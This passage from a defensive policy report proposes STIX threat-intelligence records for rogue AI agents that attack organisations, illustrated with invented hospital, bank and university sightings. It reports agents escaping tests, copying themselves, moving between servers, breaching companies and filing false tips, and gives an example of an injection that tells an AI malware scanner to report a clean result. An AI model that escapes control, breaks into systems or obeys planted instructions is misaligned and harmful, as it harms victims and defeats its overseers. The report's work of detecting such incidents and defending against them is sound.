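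Pustozerova and colleagues drew on the views of 23 experts and found no security reporting standard for AI agents. They focused mainly on agents compromised by attackers. They argue that a report on such an agent should follow its whole *trajectory*, the sequence of steps that led to the incident. A poisoned memory can cause damage long after an attacker plants it, so they want a record of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory. They would also record how agents communicated and when one delegated work to another, since the delegation may show where the breach began. They contrast this with a framework for non-security incidents by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, which has less of this detail.

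They suggest that their description of an agent might also work for incidents that an agent caused, such as those at OpenAI and Anthropic. That seems plausible, but the operator would have to supply most of the information. The hospital can't see what an attacking agent wrote to its memory unless investigators recover the machine or the agent sends its memory to a decoy.

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a record for agents that an adversary has instructed, which producers can convert to STIX. The record separates an injection into parts, including what carried the instruction, how it reached the model, whether it persists and what it was meant to achieve. For example, if a malicious program contains an instruction for an AI malware scanner to reply that it found no malware, the program is the carrier and a clean result is the intended effect. This record describes the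 attack on an AI system, so it could supplement an agent record but not replace it.

*A STIX Schema Design for Interoperable Feature Sharing Among AI Security Models* (Kim and Kim, 2025) proposes the closest match by name, an `x-ai-model` object. It has fields for the name, version and score of a defender's model, such as a classifier that flagged the bank's false invoice. If a feed also used `x-ai-model` for attackers' models, a receiver might not be able to tell whether a model had carried out the attack or detected it. The object also uses the deprecated `x-` convention, and OASIS warns that future versions of STIX may not support it.

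dogesec has made an observable for AI prompts, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) suggests extending STIX and TAXII with fields for threats such as prompt injection and attempts to poison a model. Neither includes an object for a running agent that carries out an attack.

### Same agent, copy or same operator

If the hospital and the bank each see an agent, a week apart, the two could be connected in several ways:

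| Claim | What it means | Evidence for it | How to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | one running copy, seen twice | its memory and task continue from one attack to the next | `duplicate-of` |
| Copy | one agent started from the other's saved state | a log of the copying, or memories that match up to a certain time | `copied-from` |
| Same operator | one party directs both agents | the same account, console or human instructions | `same-operator-as`, or `operated-by` the same identity |
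| Same kind | both use the same model and harness | matching files or fingerprints | no direct relationship |

These differences affect what defenders should do. If the bank and the hospital saw the same agent, stopping it ends both attacks. If they saw an agent and its copy, stopping one leaves the other running. A surviving copy would know any password that was in the original's memory when it was copied, but not those the original stole later, unless the two communicate. Two agents with the same operator may have no information in common, but investigators can look for one person instead of two. If the agents are only of the same kind, a detection rule for one may catch the other, but stopping one doesn't affect the other.

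A copy may also have a new operator. If one criminal steals an agent's files from another, `copied-from` would be correct but `same-operator-as` would be wrong.

An agent that moves to a new server is a borderline case. Someone, possibly the agent itself, saves its memory, starts the harness on the new server and loads the memory there. If the old copy stops, it makes sense to treat the two as one agent that moved. If the old copy keeps running, there are two agents, and they will grow less alike as they have different experiences.

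An outsider can look for signs that both were active at the same time. These signs can mislead because different computers' clocks often disagree, a problem that Pustozerova and colleagues mention for incidents spread across several machines. An overlap of two days is still good evidence of two agents, but one of two minutes proves little.

Chan and colleagues reached similar conclusions about the IDs that providers assign. They tentatively suggest that an instance should keep its ID when a user reloads a saved session. If the user instead generates a second answer to the same message and continues both conversations, each branch should get its own ID and a link to their common ancestor. They admit that users could avoid such links by copying an old conversation into a new session by hand. A missing link is therefore weak evidence that two instances are unrelated.

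Their rule for a change of model suits threat records less well. The system part of the ID changes with the model, so an agent gets a new ID when its model is swapped. If an ARTEX operator swapped models during an attack but kept the agent's memory, the hospital would want to treat it as the same agent, with two `runs-on` relationships that cover different dates.

### Three invented sightings

Suppose three organisations report attacks by agents in October. The hosting companies for the first two servers have supplied their payment records.

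| | Sighting 1 | Sighting 2 | Sighting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by | hospital | bank | university |
| Date | 12 October | 19 October | 20 October |
| Server | 203.0.113.71 | 198.51.100.24 | 192.0.2.118 |
| Harness | ARTEX | not identified | ARTEX |
| Model | Model A | Model B | Model A |
| Wallet that paid | `0x52ab...71d0` | `0x52ab...71d0` | not known |

Each sighting starts with its own agent instance, because it is easier to join two records later than to separate one that wrongly combines two agents. The bank notices that the hospital has published the same wallet address and adds a relationship between the first two agents. The JSON below leaves out the servers, the harness, and the properties that every real object needs:

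```json
[
  { "type": "agent-instance", "id": "agent-instance--1",
    "operator_status": "unknown", "run_status": "unknown" },
  { "type": "agent-instance", "id": "agent-instance--2",
    "operator_status": "unknown", "run_status": "unknown" },
  { "type": "agent-instance", "id": "agent-instance--3",
    "operator_status": "unknown", "run_status": "unknown" },

  { "type": "sighting", "id": "sighting--11",
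    "sighting_of_ref": "agent-instance--1",
    "where_sighted_refs": ["identity--hospital"],
    "first_seen": "2026-10-12T04:05:00Z" },
  { "type": "sighting", "id": "sighting--12",
    "sighting_of_ref": "agent-instance--2",
    "where_sighted_refs": ["identity--bank"],
    "first_seen": "2026-10-19T22:40:00Z" },
  { "type": "sighting", "id": "sighting--13",
    "sighting_of_ref": "agent-instance--3",
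    "where_sighted_refs": ["identity--university"],
    "first_seen": "2026-10-20T01:15:00Z" },

  { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--21",
    "relationship_type": "funded-by", "confidence": 90,
    "source_ref": "agent-instance--1", "target_ref": "wallet--1" },
  { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--22",
    "relationship_type": "funded-by", "confidence": 90,
    "source_ref": "agent-instance--2", "target_ref": "wallet--1" },

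  { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--23",
    "relationship_type": "runs-on", "confidence": 70,
    "source_ref": "agent-instance--1", "target_ref": "software--model-a" },
  { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--24",
    "relationship_type": "runs-on", "confidence": 70,
    "source_ref": "agent-instance--2", "target_ref": "software--model-b" },
  { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--25",
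    "relationship_type": "runs-on", "confidence": 70,
    "source_ref": "agent-instance--3", "target_ref": "software--model-a" },

  { "type": "relationship", "id": "relationship--26",
    "created_by_ref": "identity--bank",
    "relationship_type": "same-operator-as", "confidence": 60,
    "source_ref": "agent-instance--2", "target_ref": "agent-instance--1",
    "description": "The same wallet paid for both servers.",
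    "extensions": {
      "extension-definition--10": {
        "extension_type": "property-extension",
        "evidence_source": "hosting-record" } } }
]
```

The wallet is fairly good evidence of a connection between the first two agents, because whoever made the payments needed its secret key. Most likely, one party paid for both servers. That party could be an operator with two unrelated agents, an operator with an agent and its copy, or an agent that moved and changed models. It could also be a company that rents servers on behalf of its customers, so the bank has set the confidence at 60. The evidence doesn't justify `duplicate-of` or `copied-from`.

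The link between the first and third agents is much weaker, because hundreds of ARTEX consoles could be using Model A. Their records therefore link to the same model and tool, but not to each other. The second and third agents share no known features.

Software that groups any agents sharing a linked object would still combine all three by mistake, joining the second agent to the first through the wallet and the first to the third through the model. It would then show one attacker behind all three attacks. Software should merge agent records only when a `duplicate-of` relationship links them, preferably one above a minimum confidence.

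### When the bank finds out more

Suppose the bank learns on 5 November that the wallet belongs to a company that pays for thousands of customers' servers. The payment records were right, so both `funded-by` relationships can stay. But the shared wallet is no longer a good reason to think the agents have the same operator, so the bank revokes `relationship--26`.

The hospital's software should receive the revoked version at its next poll. It should then stop treating the two agents as having the same operator and recalculate any count or alert that depended on the link, though STIX leaves this to the software. The revoked object is a relationship, so the hospital will never receive the correction if it requests only agent instances and sightings from the server.

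A company that combines several feeds could cause a longer-lasting error. Suppose it had merged the first two agents into one record and sold that record to other hospitals. The merged record would have a new identifier and a new creator, so the bank couldn't revoke it. If the company had linked its record to the originals with `derived-from`, its software could find the records that need checking. Without those links, the mistake might remain in customers' systems for years.

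If the hospital discovers the mistake first, it can tell the bank and publish a STIX *opinion*, an object for agreeing or disagreeing with another organisation's record.

Better evidence can also strengthen a connection. Suppose the bank recovers the second agent's memory, which contains the first agent's working notes up to 17 October. If the first agent was still attacking the hospital on 25 October, the second is probably a copy, and the bank can publish a `copied-from` relationship. If the first agent stopped on 17 October, it may have moved to the second server, which would support `duplicate-of`. The notes alone aren't conclusive, because an operator could have given them to a different agent.

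OASIS advises producers to create a new object, rather than a new version of the old one, if a change would make existing relationships useless. Changing `run_status` from `running` to `stopped` only requires a new version. But if the bank found that the second "agent" was a person typing commands, it should revoke the agent instance and describe the person in a new object.

### Sightings are not agents

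The three sightings could be of three agents, or of one agent that changed its server, model and wallet between sightings. Counting each sighting as a separate agent would give a total of three in either case.

The error can be much larger. If one agent moves to a new server every day for 30 days and attacks five organisations from each, the victims could correctly report 150 sightings from 30 addresses, all of the same agent. In one of the incidents that AI companies disclosed, a security vendor and 14 other systems installed a malicious software package, according to TechRadar. That could similarly produce 15 victims' reports about one package.

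Estimates of the agents that nobody has seen are even more sensitive to this. A common method compares two independent lists, as in the earlier calculation about threat feeds. Suppose there are 100 agents, and two monitoring networks each detect 50 of them at random. About 25 should be on both lists, which gives the right total:

```
50 × 50 ÷ 25 = 100
```

Now suppose the agents change servers and wallets so often that analysts recognise only five of the 25 shared agents. The other 20 look like different agents on each list, and the estimate becomes

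```
50 × 50 ÷ 5 = 500
```

If each network has also recorded every agent twice under different identifiers, each list has 100 entries. With the same five matches, the estimate rises to 2,000, or 20 times the true number.

If analysts instead treated every agent with the same model and harness as one agent, they would find too many matches and the estimate would be too low. Sightings can also undercount agents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but the company could have reported it as one intrusion. The `count` property on a sighting wouldn't help, because it gives the number of times someone saw the threat, not the number of agents.

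*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) introduced *variants* to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. A variant is a further case with the same system, goals, technical failings, harms and harmed population as a known incident. If a facial recognition system at a checkpoint misidentifies 1,000 people from one group, the database can treat the cases as variants of one incident. Each variant's identifier includes the incident, the variant and the organisation that assigned the number, so people can refer to one case without counting it as a new incident.

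STIX sightings can do the same for agents if each one points to an existing agent instance whenever the evidence supports it. A feed could then publish separate totals for sightings, addresses, agent instances and operators. Before the bank's correction, the totals for the three October attacks would have been three sightings, three addresses, one to three agent instances and one to three operators.

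## Who would supply the records and how a format gets adopted

The bank could link two of the October agents only because hosting companies had supplied their payment records. Even with those records, nobody could tell whether a person had instructed either agent, because the operators held that evidence.

Several parties usually hold the evidence about an agent's attack. The developer or operator has the prompts, the reasoning logs and the model's identity. Cloud and payment companies know who opened the accounts, and the victim has logs of what the agent accessed. The table lists the main fields of an agent record, with a suggestion for how to share each one.

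| Field | Who has the evidence | Why they may not share it | What might allow sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | model provider, or an operator with its own copy | the model may be unreleased | the model family only, marked amber |
| Harness | operator | it may still have the flaw that let the agent out | name and version, after a repair |
| Who instructed the action | operator | lawsuits, trade secrets, personal data in prompts | a standard value and a short explanation; full transcripts marked red, for the victim's investigators |
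| Operator's identity | hosting company, payment company, model provider | privacy law, a police investigation | a random label for each customer |
| Wallet | hosting company, payment company | it may belong to an innocent reseller | the address, marked amber until someone checks the owner |
| Server address | victim, hosting company | few reasons | the address, marked green or clear, with an expiry date |
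| Stolen keys and tokens | victim, issuer | a reader could use them | the issuer's label or a hash, after cancellation |
| What the agent did | victim | patient data, or a weakness that is still open | ATT&CK numbers, times and counts |
| Number of attacks | national agency or industry group | a small total can reveal a victim | totals by industry, with small groups merged |

A random label lets others see that one customer rented two servers without learning the customer's name. Merging small groups matters because a total of one attack on "children's hospitals in Wales" would identify the victim.

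If privacy law forbids a hosting company from naming its customer, an amber marking doesn't make the disclosure legal, and the hospital would need the police or a court to get the name.

Each company can publish its own part of the record in STIX, with its own markings, but the companies still have to work out that they are describing the same agent. The hospital would start with an address and a time from its logs. The hosting company could use them to find the rented machine and the model service it contacted. The model provider could then look for an account that received requests from that machine at that time. The search fails if the agent went through someone else's proxy, or if any of the companies has deleted its logs.

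Deletion is a serious problem because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. OpenAI's 84-day delay in notifying Australia would have left such an organisation six days to save the earliest logs. TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, so a victim with 90-day logs would already have lost its records of the breach.

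Some incidents may go unreported because developers never notice them. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from tests over the summer. The president of METR told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their test agents, because there is too much data for people to read.

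### What the agencies ask developers to share

The last three of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA deal with reporting. The agencies advise developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including companies it only passed through to reach its target. They also advise developers to give the victims' investigators timelines and transcripts, according to National Law Review.

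After making any legally required reports, developers can voluntarily tell NIST and NSA about control incidents and near-misses. The practices call for these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, rather than only on which systems it broke into. This information would fill the biggest gap in a victim's record.

The practices also cover evidence quality. Developers should keep logs that are hard to tamper with and detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did, including actions the controls blocked. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them.

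National Law Review's summary of all ten practices mentions no standard format for any of this. The agencies also leave severity scores for future work, so two developers could score the same incident very differently.

Lawyers may limit what developers share. The practices don't address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. National Law Review advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve that protection. A developer that follows this advice may not want to give the hospital its full findings.

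NIST published Internal Report 8621, its report on its May workshop, on 2 November, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Participants called for common documentation and reporting formats. They also saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST has not yet proposed a format. It plans to examine what information people need to share about AI incidents, and ExecutiveGov reports that this could lead to updates of its guides to log management and threat information sharing. The plan has no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

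Participants suggested that customers write audit rights, incident notices and commitments to preserve evidence into their contracts. These terms would help the hospital if its own scheduling assistant misbehaved, but not if a test agent broke in from a laboratory with which the hospital had no contract. A readiness checklist from SANS covers whether an organisation knows whom to call and what to request if a vendor's internal test breaches its systems.

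### The complaint that victims were left out

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar that none of the outside victims was training or evaluating agents when an agent reached it. Developers following the practices would monitor the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, but the practices omit the identity layer, which is the accounts, permissions and tokens an agent uses to act on other companies' services. Logs from that layer are especially useful because the receiving service, rather than the agent, writes them.

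The practices also call for a developer to cancel only the credentials it controls. If an agent created a new access token inside the hospital's email system, the hospital would have to find and cancel it.

The agencies don't seem to have answered this directly. The closest reply is NIST's statement, reported in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that future phases may address the training and evaluation of agentic AI, and that would still be guidance for developers. But the criticism is a little too strong, because the agencies cite a separate federal report on protecting identity tokens and ask developers to set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents. The point about monitoring still seems fair.

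Australia's guidance of 12 November, *Securing AI testing environments*, is also for testers and excludes systems in everyday use. Advice from Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, is more useful to the hospital. He recommends listing an AI system's API keys, service accounts and delegation tokens (temporary permissions to act for someone else) before anything goes wrong. With such a list, the hospital could work out which of its own accounts an agent had used.

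### Existing channels for sharing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has a founding mandate to set up secure channels for sharing information. It described them at the May workshop in slides that NIST published as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The channels cover weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Information about threats can include indicators, but only for attempts to access or manipulate a model. An address from which an agent attacked a hospital doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. The slides don't specify a data format.

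The Forum also warns against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting obligations. A developer might not send a quick, uncertain record if a regulator could treat it as a formal admission. A common format could therefore label each record as an informal warning or an official report, although the label might not bind a regulator.

CISA's 2025 playbook for AI cybersecurity incidents has a similar gap. Its definition of such an incident, quoted in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), covers events that endanger an AI system, systems that depend on it, or the information they hold. That would include an attack on the hospital's scheduling assistant but not an agent's attack on the hospital's ordinary computers. Raunak and Cihon, who work at NIST, suggest a second category for harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. CISA tested a draft of the playbook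 with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) follows NIST's general incident guide, separates the responsibilities of AI providers from those of their customers, and has a section on sharing information with the wider community. The coalition is an OASIS project, so it would be a good place to look for organisations willing to try a STIX extension.

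None of these bodies seems to have published machine-readable fields for an agent that carries out an attack.

The closest equivalent in daily use is CISA's online incident form. On 9 November, CISA announced a new version that uses ATT&CK terms so its analysts can compare reports and spot attacks that may be connected. According to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026), the form should take about 30 minutes, including gathering the information. It sorts incidents into four broad categories: malicious software, deception of staff or users, hacking, and harm by insiders. The hospital could report an agent's break-in as hacking, but none of the four categories would show that an agent did it.

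Only federal civilian agencies now have to report to CISA. A rule awaiting White House approval in November would require many critical infrastructure organisations to report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA has not said whether these organisations would use the same form as the agencies. If they did, one optional question about AI agents could collect more reports than a STIX extension that few companies support.

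### Four ways to introduce a format

| Route | Who decides | What it provides | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private STIX extension | the organisations that use it | a full agent record, as soon as they agree | other receivers may ignore it |
| OASIS-approved extension | the OASIS committee | a public schema, and possibly a place in STIX | several votes and no fixed timetable |
| MISP object template | each user locally, MISP's maintainers for the public library | a form that analysts can fill in straight away | other STIX software may not understand it |
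| ATT&CK or ATLAS contribution | MITRE | a shared name for a behaviour | no record of a particular agent |

A private extension needs nobody's permission. Five hospitals and a hosting company could agree on one within a month and find out which fields they actually use. A draft policy from OASIS recognises such extensions as suitable for experiments and for groups that share only among themselves. To get an extension into STIX itself, its authors would go through roughly these steps:

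1. They write a schema, an extension definition object, documentation and examples. OASIS also encourages them to supply software, preferably in Python, with tests.
2. They offer the extension to the committee. If it votes to accept, the authors sign a licence agreement and OASIS puts a copy in its public repository.
3. The committee holds a ballot on whether to make the extension a *specification candidate*, which means it expects the extension to join a future version of STIX.
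4. Committee members prepare a working draft, and the whole committee reviews it.
5. If the draft is ready, the editors add it to the draft of the next STIX version. Otherwise it goes back to its authors with comments.
6. OASIS publishes the new version, which may still leave the extension out.

The committee can also vote to recommend an extension that stays in someone else's repository. This may be the most realistic aim for an agent format, because its authors will probably have to change it often and would keep control of it.

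After step 2, only committee members can work on the copy given to OASIS, and everyone else has to send suggestions to a mailing list. The original authors can keep developing their own copy under a different name, but the two versions may then diverge. The committee may also accept several candidates for the same concept, so approval doesn't guarantee that everyone will use one format.

Early users might have to convert their data if the extension joins STIX, because standard objects don't carry an extension's identifier. The committee can accept both forms, accept the old form with a warning, or reject the old form. OASIS thinks accepting it with a warning would usually cause the fewest problems.

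Fields that copy the agencies' definition of a control incident would probably stay in an extension permanently. OASIS usually keeps outside frameworks, such as ATT&CK, out of the core standard because their owners revise them on their own schedules.

MISP templates are quicker. A template is a short JSON file that lists the fields and the type of data each one holds. An analyst can use it locally the same day and offer it to the public library later. MISP can export its objects as STIX, but an unusual template becomes a custom object that other STIX products may store but not otherwise use. One of the OASIS committee's chairs in 2025 was from CIRCL, the Luxembourg response centre that leads MISP's development, so the two projects have at least a personal link.

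MITRE's catalogues could supply terms for the records, such as a name for one copy of an agent starting another. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network have called for an extension of ATLAS or something like it, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Anyone can propose an entry, but an ATT&CK entry would need evidence from real attacks.

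### A small core or a detailed schema

One strong argument for a detailed schema is that logs disappear, so a fact not collected in the first few weeks may be impossible to recover. But producers already leave most of STIX unused, and a victim will not fill in 40 fields during an attack. Many of the answers would also be guesses, especially about which model was used.

Records would be more complete if the format had only a few required fields. These could be what the sender saw, when they saw it, what kind of evidence they have, how confident they are, and whom to contact. The hospital needs a contact so it can ask the hosting company for the next piece of evidence. Everything else, including the wallet, model and autonomy, could be optional, with "unknown" as an accepted answer. A later version could require more fields, such as the harness, if nearly everyone was able to supply them in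 the first few hundred records.

One reason to create a new standard is that STIX assumes an adversary, and a control incident may not have one. Anthropic and Microsoft made a related objection to NIST in March, saying that existing federal incident definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. A new format could be built around the agent and its operator instead.

However, every firewall and threat platform would need new software to read a new format, whereas a STIX extension can accompany an ordinary indicator that current products can read. The hospital could block the agent's server today and wait for its supplier to support the extension. Extending STIX therefore seems the better choice for anything that another organisation's machines should act on.

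A separate format is easier to justify for incidents without technical indicators, such as an unauthorised payment. A developer could describe such incidents on a reporting form, and a STIX record could link to the report if there were also something to block.

### False reports

A feed that accepts agent records from anyone would be easy to abuse. Someone could report a competitor's server as a rogue agent and get hundreds of subscribers to block it. An agent could also submit false reports, as the fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police suggests. Honest mistakes may be more common than either, since an ordinary script can look much like an agent.

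CISA lets organisations report incidents without signing in, which is sensible for getting help to victims quickly. A feed that triggers automatic blocking should be stricter. Its manager should know who sent each record, even if subscribers don't, and should be able to suspend a sender who repeatedly submits inaccurate records. Subscribers could wait to block until a second organisation confirms the report with its own evidence. Two reports aren't independent if both came from the same commercial feed, so each should include its source.

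Waiting for confirmation would delay warnings about a new agent, because nobody else can yet confirm the first victim's report. A reasonable compromise would be to send out unconfirmed records at once, with a low confidence value and an expiry time of perhaps a day. Analysts could investigate them, and a false one would soon expire. The owner of a listed server also needs a way to object and get a prompt answer.

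### Agents that read the feed

Attackers and agents with web access can read public feeds, so they may learn from a published indicator what defenders have noticed. This matters little for a blocked address, since the operator will soon find that it no longer works, but much more for the behavior patterns that let investigators link copies of an agent, because the operator may not know about them.

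Defenders could publish addresses and file hashes widely, and share the more revealing patterns only with a vetted group under an amber or red marking. They could release those patterns once the agent has stopped. But small clinics are the least likely to belong to such a group, so they would get only the indicators that go out of date fastest. A security company could partly solve this by building the restricted patterns into products that clinics already use, without revealing them to the clinics.

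Shared transcripts also need care because an agent's prompts and notes may contain text that manipulates any AI system that reads them, whether or not anyone intended it. The October practices advise developers to treat a monitored model's output as a possible attack on the monitor. The hospital should take the same precaution if it uses an AI assistant to summarise incoming threat records, and should not let that assistant change the firewall on its own.
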